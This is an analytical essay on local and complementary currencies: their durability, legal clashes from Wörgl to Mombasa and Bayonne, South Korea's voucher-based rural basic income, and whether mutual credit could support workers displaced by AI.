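Estimates of how many local currencies survive vary widely. Collom (2005), in *Community currency in the United States*, identified 82 paper currencies that Americans had started since 1991, of which 17 were still active. Krohn and Snyder searched again in 2007 and found 10 of those 17. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Life cycle characterization*, a teaching text, says that such projects typically last no more than four or five years. They attract attention and grow while there is money for training and recruitment, then stall before enough people have joined, and members gradually leave.

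Place (2024), by contrast, reviewed 194 articles from a journal devoted to community currencies and reported that only about a quarter of the currencies studied had become inactive after seven years. This share is probably lower because researchers tend to write about currencies that last long enough to study. Collom tried to count every attempt, so the American figures are a better guide to the prospects of a new paper currency. Two of the nine French currencies in Lafuente-Sampietro's study were in serious difficulty by 2024, even though the nine were among the largest and most durable in the country.

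Businesses stay in a network if they have regular ways to spend the local currency they take in. Ithaca's credit union accepted at most one Hour per loan payment, though it let people pay any fee entirely in Hours. It then used the Hours for part of its staff's pay, gave them out as change and favoured suppliers who would take them. The food co-op accepted far more Hours than it could use, largely because a grocer spends most of its revenue on stock from elsewhere.

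Public awareness matters too. Michel and Hudon found that many people have never heard of their local currency or don't know what it is for. They cite a study in which non-members who knew more about the benefits were more willing to join. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the idea may pay more attention to it.

Ithaca's scheme cost about $9,200 to run in 2006, roughly 9% of the value of the notes in circulation, even with one part-time administrator and a lot of unpaid help. A convertible currency can earn interest on its reserve and charge conversion fees, but these raise little money. A reserve of one million euros earning 2%, plus half a million euros' worth of conversions a year at a 5% fee, would give the association 45,000 euros a year, which might pay for one employee.

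Most of the rest has to come from outside. Schroeder (2015), in *The Financing of Complementary Currencies*, cites research showing that the newer kinds of currency prosper only if they work closely with local government and have several sources of funding. Schroeder adds that public and private funding both tend to shrink in a crisis, when people need these currencies most. A town that loses tax revenue because its residents have lost their wages may have to cut the currency's grant in the same year.

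## Conflicts with the law

Wörgl's certificates were still in use when the Austrian government forced the town to withdraw them. Official letters that Ottacher cites show that the central bank objected in July 1932, before the town had paid out any certificates. The usual version of the story, which September repeats, has the bank stepping in later, after the mayor had spoken to 170 other mayors in June 1933 and many of them wanted to copy him.

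### The monopoly on issuing money

The bank's Innsbruck branch learned of the plan from a newspaper. By the next day the finance ministry had telegraphed the governor of Tyrol to stop it. The district head, whose office would have to issue the ban, sided with the town. He argued that the certificates weren't emergency money, because nobody had to accept them at face value, and recommended waiting to see how they worked. His office did not ban them until 5 January 1933.

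The ban relied on Article 122 of the central bank's statutes, which allowed only the bank to issue banknotes, or bearer notes and interest-free debt certificates that might serve as money. Any other issuer faced a fine of ten times the value of the issue, with a minimum of 10,000 schillings. A fine based on the 12,600 schillings in circulation at Wörgl's peak would have been 126,000 schillings, more than the public works of 1932 seem to have cost. The article might not have covered debt certificates that paid interest, as Detroit's scrip did, but Wörgl's certificates charged their holders a fee instead.

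The governor rejected the town's appeal in February. The town then appealed to the administrative court in Vienna, although its lawyer thought it would probably lose. This appeal did not suspend the ban, so the town was now paying its workers in illegal money.

The meeting with the 170 mayors made the government act faster. The central bank's Innsbruck branch had just warned that some local Raiffeisen banks were becoming more favorable to the idea, and several towns were preparing their own issues. In Wörgl, the ban had come six months after the council's vote. Imst voted for its own certificates on 24 July 1933 and received a ban the next day. Lilienfeld arranged for a cooperative to issue "trade purchase letters" instead, hoping to avoid a conflict with the central bank.

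In July the government ordered Wörgl to call in its notes. Ottacher writes that the town had withdrawn them by 15 September, after the authorities threatened to send the police, but the mayor's report gives the date as 1 September. On 18 November the court dismissed the appeal. It ruled only on whether the ban was lawful, not on whether the notes had done any good.

The government's argument against Wörgl's scrip was stronger than the town's admirers usually admit. It conceded that one town's scrip might not matter, but warned of what would happen if every town issued some. The Tyrolean newspaper of the mayor's own Social Democratic party agreed, noting that Vienna could then print scrip on an enormous scale. Austrians had lost their savings to hyperinflation only a decade earlier, and the runaway growth of Córdoba's Lecor shows that the fear was reasonable. Still, requiring towns to back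 their notes with a full deposit would have addressed most of the concern.

Germany had already banned the Wära, the private scrip that inspired Wörgl's. After the Reichsbank investigated, prosecutors charged a mine owner who paid his workers in Wära with issuing banknotes illegally, but the local court found no offence. The finance ministry banned the scrip anyway in October 1931, and the mine owner had to lay off most of his miners.

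### Forgery charges in Mombasa

Kenya's authorities targeted the organisers of the Bangla-Pesa, a local currency, as individuals. The non-profit Koru-Kenya launched the currency in May 2013 in Bangladesh, a poor district of Mombasa. Koru-Kenya's leader was Will Ruddick, an American economist and former Peace Corps volunteer, according to CFI.co's *Complimentary Currencies* (2013).

The Bangla-Pesa was a mutual credit system that used paper vouchers. TechMoran's *Forget Bitcoins, Kenya’s Bangla-Pesa Might Be New Currency For Offline Communities* describes how a business that found four guarantors received vouchers as a credit line and agreed to accept them from other members. *Complementary Currencies for Sustainable Development in Kenya* (Ruddick, Richards and Bendell, 2015) puts trade among 109 businesses at launch at about 50 euros a day, or less than half a euro each.

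Eighteen days after the launch, police arrested Ruddick and five others. The police first accused them of links to a secessionist movement, according to Truthdig's *The Crime of Alleviating Poverty*. When that accusation failed, the central bank asked the public prosecutor to charge Ruddick with forgery. The six faced up to seven years in prison. The bank's stated reason for the request was that the currency could destabilise the economy, according to Global Voices' *Kenya Bans NGO's Local Complementary Currency, Arrests Project Leaders* (2013).

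A currency with a turnover of about 18,000 euros a year (50 × 365) could not have done that. The bank may have been worried about imitators, as Austria's was, and Ruddick told Shareable that he hoped to spread the model to slums across Kenya.

The trial was due to begin on 17 July. According to Grassroots Economics' *Bangla-Pesa's Fate in the hands of the DPP*, the director of public prosecutions recalled the file two days earlier, apparently because of a petition and wide public interest. He dropped all the charges on 20 August, after consulting the central bank and the tax authority.

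Ruddick (2013), in *Bangla-Pesa Charges Dropped*, concluded from the dropped charges that the scheme had broken no Kenyan law. That goes too far, because no court ruled on the question, and the central bank still had the vouchers that police had seized. Kenya had no policy on community currencies, as Kiguru and Upadhyaya (2020) point out in *Complementary options to development of underdevelopment*, so the organisers could not have looked up whether they needed permission. By 2020, however, Ruddick's foundation was running Sarafu, another community currency.

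Shareable reports a similar case in Brazil, where in 2003 police arrested Joaquim Melo, the organiser of a local currency called Palmas, for issuing false money. The court sided with Melo, and the government later made the scheme part of its own policy.

### Can a city pay its bills in eusko?

France has had written rules for local currencies since 2014. The monetary code, as reproduced in Caisse des Dépôts (2022), allows only associations, cooperatives and other organisations of the "social and solidarity economy" to issue them, and issuing the currency must be their sole purpose, so a city cannot issue its own. In a written reply to the Assemblée nationale, the government called local money a payment instrument, like a voucher, and not a currency in the legal sense.

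French law did not settle whether a city could make payments in a local currency it did not issue. In July 2017 the council of Bayonne, in the French Basque Country, voted to accept the eusko for municipal services. It also agreed to pay councillors' allowances, grants and suppliers' invoices in eusko if the recipients asked. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, challenged only the payments.

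He argued that a ministerial order of December 2012 lists the ways public bodies may pay, and that the list does not include local currency. Euskal Moneta, the association that runs the eusko, replied in *Oui à l'innovation !* that the order was obsolete, because a 2012 decree had allowed towns to use any means of payment in the monetary code and the 2014 law had added local currencies to that code. The city also had a more practical defence, which was that it would pay only in euros. Its accountant would send euros to the association, which would then credit the recipient with eusko.

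A judge in Pau refused to suspend the agreement, but the appeal judge suspended it in May 2018. In CAA de Bordeaux (2018), the judge accepted that the city would not be paying directly in eusko, but found that its debt would be settled only through the association, which was not legally authorised to make payments for a town. In this interim decision, the judge found serious doubt about the agreement's legality and left the final answer to a full hearing.

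The city and the prefect settled a month later, so no court gave that answer. Ville de Bayonne's *Avenant à la convention avec Euskal Moneta* (2018) sets out the new procedure:

1. Someone to whom the city owes money signs a mandate allowing the association to collect it.
2. The city's accountant pays the association in euros.
3. The association credits the person's account with the same number of eusko.

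The money moves just as it would have under the old agreement, and only the legal description has changed. The city now pays a debt in euros to an agent the creditor has chosen, and what the agent does next is a matter for the agent and the creditor.

The government defended this compromise in 2021, in the Assemblée nationale's *Usage des monnaies locales par les collectivités territoriales*. It argued that because nobody has to accept local money, towns should not be able to impose it on their staff or suppliers. It also wanted public bodies to uphold the euro as the only official currency, and feared making private currencies such as Diem, formerly Facebook's Libra, seem respectable.

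The procedure has since spread. *Local Complementary Currencies & Local Authorities*, a guide from the French local authority network RTES, counts 38 authorities that can use the eusko. It also reports that the chamber of commerce in Angoulême pays part of its employees' pay rises and bonuses in the local currency. Another RTES guide reports that some towns pay part of their staff's salaries this way.

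Paying in eusko would not help a town that has run out of money, because Bayonne needs a euro for every eusko its creditors receive. Detroit, by contrast, paid its employees in scrip because it lacked dollars. Bayonne can steer its spending towards local shops, but it makes no profit from issuing money.

### Wages in scrip

American law is much stricter about wages because of how company towns paid workers. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many remote coal and timber companies owned the workers' houses and the only shop. Workers who needed money before payday could draw an advance in scrip. The company store accepted scrip at face value, but other people accepted it only at a discount, if at all. The employer could then recover part of the wage by charging high prices at the store.

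Historians disagree about how often this happened. The economic historian Price Fishback found that prices in coal-company stores were often close to those in independent shops nearby, since mines had to compete for workers. This competition protected miners who could move to another mine much more than those who couldn't.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay the minimum wage and overtime in cash or in a form that workers can cash at face value, such as a cheque. The Labor Department's rules exclude scrip, tokens and coupons. Many states apply similar requirements to all wages. The early discount on Detroit's scrip shows why workers need this protection. Detroit could pay its employees in scrip because the Act did not yet exist. Congress later extended the Act to local government employees.

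A grant is not a wage, so these rules would not prevent an American government from giving displaced workers a restricted currency. Poor households already receive government benefits that they can spend only on food. But if a town paid people in local notes to repair roads, as Wörgl did with its relief workers, they would probably count as employees and the town would owe them dollars.

### When a local currency counts as e-money

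Digital local currencies also come under payment law. European Union law defines e-money as an electronic balance that an issuer provides in exchange for ordinary money and that others accept as payment. The 100 digital eusko that a resident buys for 100 euros closely resemble e-money. Mutual credit usually falls outside the definition because nobody pays money in.

*Article L311-6 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* (French Business Law) requires local currency issuers to follow the rules for banks, payment firms or e-money companies if their activity falls into one of those categories. In *Question écrite n° 65269* (Assemblée nationale), the deputy Daniel Boisserie objected that these rules made it difficult for associations to offer exchange into euros, even though they could seek an exemption from licensing.

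Most French local currencies do not let residents change their units back into euros, but full e-money rules would give consumers the right to do so at face value at any time. Businesses would have only the redemption rights in their contracts, so the issuer could still charge them a 5% fee.

Small issuers can avoid these rules if only a limited network of businesses accepts their currency. Once payments exceed one million euros in 12 months, the issuer must notify the regulator, which decides whether the exemption still applies. A town that gave 100 people 1,000 euros a month in local currency would pass that threshold within a year, even if they spent each unit only once.

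The rules are tighter for a currency on a blockchain. Since June 2024 the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has covered stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of something else, such as the euro. Outside the limited-network exemption, anyone who holds a token tied to the euro can redeem it at face value without a fee, so the issuer could not use a conversion fee to discourage shops from cashing out. Demurrage would also be hard to reconcile with the right to full face value.

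Britain kept the EU's e-money rules and the exemption for limited networks when it left the bloc, and its own regime for stablecoin issuers is due to start in October 2027. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 restricts the issue of payment stablecoins to approved issuers with full reserves, and takes effect no later than January 2027. A local currency that exists only in an ordinary database is not a stablecoin under the Act, but its issuer may need a state money-transmission licence.

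### Tax on trades in credits

People who earn credits generally owe the same tax as if they had earned money. In the United States, the IRS counts credits from a barter exchange as income when they reach the member's account, even if the member hasn't spent them. The exchange must report members' sales to the IRS.

Sellers who are paid in local credits may not have the national money to pay tax on the sale. Suppose a credit is valued at one euro and a European carpenter charges 1,200 credits for a job, including value-added tax at 20%. The carpenter owes the state 200 euros but has received no euros. Networks such as WIR reduce this problem by letting members take part of the price in national money. A displaced worker who lived mainly on credits would not have that money to draw on, though people with very low earnings often owe little or no tax. Tax-backed scrip avoids the problem because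 the issuer accepts it as payment for taxes.

### Which currencies governments tolerate

Size does not explain which currencies get into legal trouble. The Bangla-Pesa's organisers faced prison over 50 euros a day, while the far larger WIR has operated for ninety years. Convertibility does not explain it either, since Wörgl's certificates were convertible and WIR credits are not.

Who issues the currency seems to matter more. In the early 1930s, more than a hundred Swiss municipalities, including Lucerne and Biel, were involved in a plan to issue scrip. According to Ottacher, they gave up when the Swiss central bank made clear it would not tolerate this. The Swiss authorities later refused to let Wörgl's mayor into the country to lecture. WIR survived there even though it too began with scrip. It was a private network that businesses chose to join, and it accepted supervision by the banking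 commission. A town's scrip is more of a threat to a central bank because wages and taxes can spread it to every household.

Argentina is the main exception. The federal government was as short of pesos as the provinces, so it issued a parallel currency of its own instead of stopping theirs. It stopped tolerating these currencies once the central bank could print enough pesos again. A country with large profits from AI would probably have plenty of national money, so its government would have less reason to tolerate a town that printed its own.

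## Basic income paid in local currency

Since February 2026, South Korea's government has paid residents of selected rural counties a basic income, a regular payment with no means test or work requirement, in local-currency vouchers that they can spend only near home. Taxes fund the vouchers, so nobody has to trust a new issuer. The Brazilian city of Maricá runs a similar program with oil revenue.

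A basic income paid in local currency gives people purchasing power but limits where they can use it. Researchers have to compare the scheme with no payment to find the effect of the payment, and with the same sum in ordinary money to find the effect of the restriction. Most published results do not separate the two effects.

### 150,000 won a month

The Korean scheme is meant to slow the depopulation of the countryside. Everyone who registers in a participating county and has lived there for at least 30 days can claim 150,000 won a month, roughly $100, as credit on a card or phone. The government started with ten counties and added seven in the summer. These were the figures at the end of October, according to the newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스's *17개 군에 월 15만원 풀었더니…인구·가맹점 늘고 창업도 활기* (2026):

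| | First ten counties | Seven added counties |
|---|---|---|
| First payments | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Eligible residents | 325,000 | 185,000 |
| Applicants | 314,000 | 178,000 |
| Paid out (billion won) | 428.8 | 88.0 |
| Share already spent | 94.4% | 87.1% |

The vouchers would replace only 7% of the pay from a full-time minimum-wage job in South Korea, which is about 2.16 million won a month in 2026. Some counties add their own money. Gurye's payment, for example, comes to 200,000 won a month, according to *Monthly basic income of 200,000 won circulates within community in Gurye experiment* (Kim, 2026).

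Residents normally have to spend the vouchers in their own town or rural township, mostly at businesses with annual sales below 3 billion won. The vouchers expire after three months for town residents and six months for township residents. The expiry date is a crude form of demurrage, since the vouchers keep their full value until then and lose all of it afterward. Because residents lose whatever they don't spend, the high share already spent is unsurprising.

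The national government pays 40% of the cost, and the province and the county pay 30% each. Cheongsong, one of the added counties, expects to hand out 65.7 billion won over 18 months (김, 2026, *Cheongsong-gun selected for government's rural basic income pilot project*), so its own share will be almost 20 billion won. The national share will rise to 50% in 2027 under the government's budget plan, which sets aside about 1.17 trillion won (김, 2026, *농어촌 기본소득 지역 2배 확대…프리랜서도 육아수당 150만원*).

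That money is to come from a new fund fed by extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, according to a disapproving editorial, 세계일보's *미래대응기금을 농어촌기본소득 사업에 쓴다니* (2026). Demand for AI data centres has driven much of that boom, so a small part of the gains from AI may reach Korean villages through taxes. The government could pass on the same money in won instead of local currency. Experts expect the revenue surge to be temporary, according to 정's *李정부 2030년 재정지출 1000조 시대 진입..국가채무 1700조 넘어* (2026).

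### When the restriction changes anything

Suppose a resident who received 150,000 won in cash would spend half of it in local shops and the other half online or in the nearest city. If the government pays in vouchers instead, all 150,000 won has to go to local shops. The restriction seems to have brought those shops another 75,000 won.

But most people already buy some things locally with their own money. They can pay for their usual groceries with vouchers and take the won they save to the city. How much the restriction adds therefore depends on how much of their own money they were already spending in local shops:

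| Own money spent locally before the scheme | Local spending if paid in cash | Local spending if paid in vouchers | Added by the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| 50,000 | 125,000 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| 75,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| 300,000 | 375,000 | 375,000 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the resident would have spent at least 150,000 won locally anyway, so the restriction only changes how they pay. The payment itself still brings the shops 75,000 won more than before.

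The calculation assumes that people treat vouchers like any other money, but they may not. *옥천군 농어촌 기본소득 1년…인구 늘고 마을 활력* (소, 2026) reported that residents of Okcheon county gather at the village senior centre on payday to eat fried chicken together. They might do that with cash too, but money that expires and cannot be spent outside the county probably encourages treats at local restaurants.

The restriction is hardest on people with little other money. A retired official with a good pension can use vouchers for purchases he would otherwise make in won, and hardly notice the restriction. A displaced worker with no wage has much less spending in won to replace, and may need the money for rent, a debt or a course in another city. *Complementary Currencies for Humanitarian Aid* points out that a voucher targets both the recipient and the business that accepts it. Any sales the restriction adds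 for the business come from money the recipient would have used differently.

### Yeoncheon's 333%

By April, Yeoncheon, a county north of Seoul, had paid out 16.4 billion won under the pilot, and residents had spent about 13.6 billion of it. Sales in local currency in the month to 26 April were 333% higher than in the month before the scheme began, and 436% higher in the townships, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yeoncheon County Sees Rural Basic Income Boost* (2026).

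Those percentages cover only sales paid for in local currency. Suppose a shop takes 1,000 a month, of which 100 is in local currency. Its regular customers then receive vouchers and spend 333 in vouchers on goods they used to buy with won. Sales in local currency rise by 333%, from 100 to 433, but sales in won fall from 900 to 567, so the shop still takes 1,000.

Yeoncheon's shops have probably done better than that, because their customers have more money. A flower seller there says people now buy plants they used to hesitate over. But the county was putting more than 5 billion won a month into a currency that residents had used much less before, so a huge percentage rise in its use was almost guaranteed. The number of participating shops is also weak evidence of better trade. Of the 273 businesses that newly registered to take the currency, 74 were start-ups, and the others were presumably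 existing shops that didn't want to miss out.

### Better figures from other counties

Total sales in Namhae, on the south coast, were 34.2% higher in April than a year earlier, and the county attributes 3.04 billion won of April's sales to the basic income, according to 노 (2026), in *남해 기본소득 498억 투입했지만…인구 증가세는 8개월 만에 멈춰*.

The 3.04 billion won in additional sales equals 60% of Namhae County's ordinary monthly payment of about 5.1 billion won. However, Asia Business Daily's *Namhae County Marks 100 Days of Rural Basic Income* reports that on 31 March the county gave everyone a double payment of 300,000 won to make up for January. Residents therefore had about 10.2 billion won to spend, and the additional sales were only 30% of that. The lower share seems fairer, though some of the double payment would have raised sales in May instead.

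In Okcheon, basic income paid in vouchers may have replaced some other spending in local currency. *기본소득 통했나?* (소, 2026) reports that residents spent 167.6 billion won in local vouchers between January and November 2026, up from 108.1 billion in the same months of 2025. But by early December the county had paid out 78.8 billion won in basic income, and residents had spent 96.5% of it, or about 76 billion. Other voucher spending therefore fell from 108.1 billion to about 92 billion. The periods covered by the figures differ by a few days, which is too little to explain the drop.

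One possible reason is that the 2025 total includes coupons the government gave to the whole country that summer and autumn. Another is that residents stopped loading their cards with their own money once the government began loading them. Either way, the rise in voucher spending is smaller than the amount the government put in.

Okcheon also compared nine restaurants, one from each of its towns and townships, and found their combined sales had risen by 81%. A caption to the table suggests that Okcheon counted only sales paid in vouchers. The official in charge said nine restaurants were too few to generalise from.

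Shops in North Jeolla province's scheme said that basic income made up 36% of their takings (41% in the townships and 20% in the towns), according to a survey reported in *전북 농어촌기본소득, '인구·상권·선순환' 세마리 토끼 잡다* (김, 2026). These figures show how much the shops now depend on the payment, but not how much their sales have grown. Restaurants received 24% of the spending, food shops 14% and petrol stations 9%. Most of what people pay for petrol leaves the county at once. A restaurant may buy its vegetables from a local farm, but it can also spend its takings elsewhere, because card sales are normally paid into its bank account as won.

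### Where people can spend it

Many residents complain that there are too few places to use the vouchers. In Yeoncheon, elderly people who have always shopped in town don't know where to go in their own township. In Boeun, residents objected to a monthly limit of 60,000 won on spending in certain trades, according to 소 (2026) in *농어촌 기본소득 통했다…보은군 전입인구 1000명 돌파*. Market traders in Namhae's main town wanted township residents to be able to spend their vouchers there.

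The traders' request shows that the restriction can shift trade between businesses within a county. In North Jeolla, 61% of those surveyed said they would switch from a business in town to one in a township if the service were the same. Such switching moves sales from market traders in town to township grocers selling the same goods.

The government has gradually loosened the rules on spending the vouchers, making them more useful and more like cash. In March it let residents use them at large local hospitals with emergency departments, and in September it raised the number of trades without special limits from five to seven. Namhae planned to let township residents spend vouchers at stationers and laundries in town from November, and to allow up to 50,000 won a month for taxis.

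There is a good case for some restriction where a village has lost its shops. Suppose a grocery needs 10 million won a month in sales to stay open, and the 200 people living nearby together receive 30 million won a month in basic income. If they got it in ordinary won, each household might drive to a supermarket in town, and nobody would open the grocery. Vouchers that must be spent nearby could give it enough customers, and residents without a car would benefit most. The individual calculation leaves out how one resident's shopping helps keep a shop open for the others.

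There are some signs that the payments are drawing businesses to rural areas. By the end of October, the 17 counties had counted 1,148 new businesses, and 46.2% of those in the first ten counties were in townships, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *장터가 찾아오고 마을엔 약국·미용실도…월 15만원이 바꾼 농촌의 일상* (2026). Mobile markets now visit some villages that have no shop, and Asia Business Daily's *Yeongyang County's Basic Income Revitalizes Local Neighborhood Economy* describes plans for another mobile market in Yeongyang.

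In Namhae, 95 shops opened between March and May, but 48 closed. The pilot is due to end in 2027, and a grocery that gets 41% of its revenue from basic income could hardly survive without those payments.

### New residents, and who lost them

The population of the first ten counties grew by 4.7%, from 319,005 in September 2025 to 334,150 in May 2026, according to Kim's *'Move your address, get $98 a month?'* (2026). Yeoncheon gained 2,245 people, or 5.5%, in about a year, according to 이데일리's *연천 농어촌 기본소득 인구증가 '효과'…1년사이 2245명↑* (2026).

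Namhae recorded 9 births and 55 deaths in September, so a county like this can grow only by drawing people from other places, which then lose residents. Boeun gained 1,079 newcomers in the seven weeks after the government selected it, before anyone received a payment. The county totals do not show how many came from neighbouring counties that were also losing people.

Some newcomers did not actually live in the counties where they applied. By the end of August, the first ten counties had ruled 10,224 applications ineligible, according to *농어촌 기본 소득 부적격 신청 1만 건 넘어* (조, 2026). In 4,098 cases the applicant had left the county before the payment, and in 2,448 the applicant lived there fewer than three days a week. The counties had found only 33 people whom they had already paid by mistake, which could mean either that the checks work well or that they miss most of the fraud.

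The inflow has slowed, too. Namhae's population peaked at 41,143 in June and then fell for three months. The county thinks people with existing ties to it moved early. By the autumn, Cheongyang was also shrinking again, and Jeongseon and Yeongyang had stopped growing. Okcheon and Yeoncheon were still gaining people.

### The evaluation comes after the expansion

President Lee Jae Myung firmly supports the scheme. When he visited two of the counties in October, he promised to extend it to more farming and fishing communities, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026). In December the government chose 19 more counties, which will bring the total to 36 in 2027, according to 이데일리's *농어촌 기본소득 17→36개 군…담양·양구 등 19곳 추가* (2026).

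The official evaluation is not due until the end of 2027. The National Assembly's budget office warned that expanding the pilot so much before then could make the evaluation less reliable, according to 이 (2026), in *李정부 현금성 지원 예산, 실적 평가 미비한데 증액*. Expanding the pilot from 17 to 36 of the country's 69 rural counties with an official population problem reduces the number left for comparison from 52 to 33, and many of those may have lost residents to the pilot counties.

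Card sales and population have grown faster in the pilot counties than in other shrinking counties. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the restriction, because every pilot county pays in vouchers. If a few counties had paid in won, researchers could have measured how much the restriction matters. Seoul runs an income trial in cash, and Park (2026) reported in *Seoul’s income trial offers dignity, choice* that a British professor praised it for giving poor households more control over their lives. But a city of more than nine million people is a poor comparison for a county of 40,000.

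The Korea Rural Economic Institute estimates that a nationwide rural scheme would cost about 5 trillion won a year. At 150,000 won a month each, or 1.8 million won a year, that would cover about 2.8 million people. Paying the same amount to all of South Korea's roughly 51 million residents would cost about 92 trillion won a year.

### What earlier Korean vouchers achieved

Korean towns had issued vouchers for years before the pilot. Residents usually bought them at a taxpayer-funded discount of up to 10%, and shops exchanged them for won. In 2020 Song Kyung-ho and Lee Hwan-woong of the Korea Institute of Public Finance, a state research body, studied business records from 2010 to 2018. They found higher sales at neighbourhood supermarkets and food shops but no significant gain for the local economy as a whole.

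Song and Lee argued that a town's vouchers mostly draw sales away from neighbouring towns. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have shop sales of 100. The first introduces discounted vouchers and draws 10 from the second, so sales are now 110 and 90. The second then introduces its own vouchers and wins the 10 back. Both towns are at 100 again, but each now pays to run a voucher scheme. They estimated the net loss for the country at 226 billion won in 2020, mostly from the cost of issuing the vouchers.

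Lee Jae Myung, then governor of Gyeonggi province and a champion of local currencies, publicly attacked the institute. His side reasonably objected that the data ended in 2018, before most towns had issued vouchers on any scale. However, the argument about neighbours doesn't depend on those data. It applies less to the rural pilot, where the national government brings in money from outside the county, but restricting where people can spend the money still mostly just moves spending from one place to another by itself.

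The nationwide payment of May 2020 gives a better idea of how much such payments add to people's spending. Every household received between 400,000 and 1 million won, most of them as card credit that expired at the end of August. They had to spend it in their own province or large city and could not use it at department stores, big supermarkets or most online shops. Kim Meeroo and Oh Yoonhae of the Korea Development Institute estimated that the payment raised card sales by about 4 trillion won, or 26% to 36% of the money paid out.

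Households spent almost all of the credit, but at least two-thirds of it replaced other spending. They presumably saved the won that this freed up or used it to pay off debts. Sales of furniture, clothes and other durable goods rose most, while restaurants and personal services, which the pandemic had hurt badly, gained much less. Namhae's 30% falls in the same range, although the two estimates cover different periods and kinds of sales.

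In July 2025 the South Korean government gave everyone at least 150,000 won in coupons, and in September it gave another 100,000 won to 90% of the population. According to an early official estimate, the first round increased spending by around 40% of the coupons' value. Such estimates cover only a few weeks, so they may include purchases that people would otherwise have made later in the year.

### Maricá and Barcelona

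Maricá, a coastal city near Rio de Janeiro, pays its basic income in mumbucas, a digital currency worth one real each. The city receives large royalties from offshore oil. It began making small payments to poor families in 2013, and at the end of 2019 it expanded the scheme to pay 130 mumbucas a month to about 42,000 people, a quarter of its residents. Recipients must have lived there for at least three years and have a household income of at most three times the minimum wage, so the scheme is not a basic income in the strict sense. They can spend mumbucas only at local businesses, which can exchange them for reais.

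When the pandemic came, Maricá raised the payment to 300 mumbucas within weeks, because the accounts already existed. The city reportedly gained formal jobs in 2020 while the state of Rio de Janeiro lost them. But it was also supporting self-employed workers and helping firms pay wages, and it funded all of this, including the basic income, with offshore oil revenue that few other cities have. It is therefore unclear how much the mumbuca helped, or whether payments in reais would have worked just as well. The three-year residency rule gives people little reason to move to Maricá for the money, in contrast to Korea.

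Barcelona's B-MINCOME trial came closer to isolating the effect of the spending restriction, because it changed the currency of only part of the payment. Between 2017 and 2019 the city topped up the incomes of about a thousand poor households. From autumn 2018, several hundred of them received a quarter of their support in REC, a digital currency that they could spend only with participating local businesses. Each REC was worth one euro, but only the businesses could change it into euros. Martín Belmonte and colleagues presented this two-currency system in a 2021 case study as a way to increase local consumption.

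Paying a quarter of the support in REC may be too little to change household spending much. A household with 800 euros of support would get 200 of it in REC, and many families already spend that much on food in their own neighbourhood. If its usual shops accepted REC, the household could buy the same groceries as before and keep its euros for the rent; otherwise, it would have to shop elsewhere. REC sales would look the same in both cases, so measuring the effect of the restriction also requires tracking how the household spends its euros.

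## Whether a remedy for slumps works for displacement by AI

South Korea and Maricá can pay residents in local currency because taxes or oil revenue fund the payments. Mutual credit needs no such revenue, so in the 1990s it looked like an answer to computers taking people's jobs. Lietaer (1999) set out the idea in detail in *The social impact of electronic money*, a working paper for the European Commission.

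### A proposal for the information age

In the autumn of 1997, unemployment was 11.7% in Germany, 12.5% in France and 20.8% in Spain. Lietaer, who later studied WIR with Stodder, expected information technology to raise it further. Factories had always laid workers off when unsold goods piled up and rehired them when orders returned. But he argued that companies were now reorganising around computers and making "strategic layoffs", and that those jobs would never come back, even if the economy recovered.

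Lietaer also thought the euro would take away the usual remedies. The new central bank would keep money tight, and governments would have to hold their deficits below 3% of GDP. Complementary currencies seemed to avoid both problems, because people could issue them without a central bank and at little public cost. He described three levels of government support. Governments could leave the currency networks alone. They could help new ones start and let unemployed people earn credits without losing benefits, as New Zealand did. Or they could fund them systematically, give tax breaks to businesses that took credits and accept credits for local taxes. He thought regions with worse unemployment should get more support.

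The forecasts Lietaer cited have proved wrong. One British survey forecast no new full-time jobs for ten years, and a metalworkers' federation predicted that within 30 years 2% of the world's workforce could make all the goods people needed. German unemployment had more than halved by 2019, with no measurable help from local currencies. Lietaer may still be right about AI, since it can do far more of a translator's work than any computer could in 1999.

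A more awkward problem with the proposal is that Lietaer was worried about jobs that would never return, but most of his evidence came from places that were short of cash, such as British towns in a recession. His closest case to displacement is a group of Canadian fishing villages where quotas had stopped the fishing and unemployment had reached 30–40%. An economic upturn would not have brought those jobs back. But the villagers' baking and car repairs did not have to compete with machines that could do the same work for a tenth of the price.

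### Five premises

For a second currency to support people whom AI has displaced, five things have to be true:

1. They have skills, and wants that nobody is meeting.
2. They are idle because they lack money to trade with one another.
3. A second currency can supply that money.
4. They can get the land, energy and materials they need.
5. They will go on buying from one another when machines sell for less.

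People keep their skills and wants when they lose a job, so these are the easiest conditions to meet. A mix of trades helps, as it did with Sarafu, so a network might do better if AI displaced cooks, plumbers and accountants than if it displaced only call-centre staff. A ledger can almost certainly provide a means of payment, as WIR has done for ninety years. It is less clear whether money is what displaced people lack, whether they can afford the inputs for their work, and whether they will buy from each other when machines are cheaper.

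### The cook and the plumber

In an invented example, a cook and a plumber each charge 100 euros for a day's work, and the customer buys the ingredients or parts separately. In a slump, both have free days because their customers have stopped spending. Each wants the other's service, but neither has 100 euros. On a shared ledger, the cook pays 100 credits for a repair and earns them back by cooking for the plumber. Each has used a day that would otherwise have been wasted to get a service that would have cost 100 euros.

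Now suppose there is no slump, but a machine supplies either service for 10 euros:

| | Slump | After displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest price for a day's work, in euros | 100 | 10 |
| Price between the cook and the plumber, in credits | 100 | 100 |
| What each saves by swapping | 100 euros | 10 euros |
| Days of paid work needed for 500 euros of rent | 5, if customers can be found | 50 |

The cook and the plumber can still swap services, and on the ledger they seem to earn what they always did. But if credits buy only services like these, nobody would pay more than 10 euros for 100 credits. The two have lost the ability to pay for things that have not become cheaper, and the ledger can't restore it because the landlord wants euros.

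The trade between the cook and the plumber is also fragile. If the cook can get 10 euros with less than a day's effort, from an odd job or a relative, the machine is the better deal and the plumber loses a customer.

### Is money what they lack?

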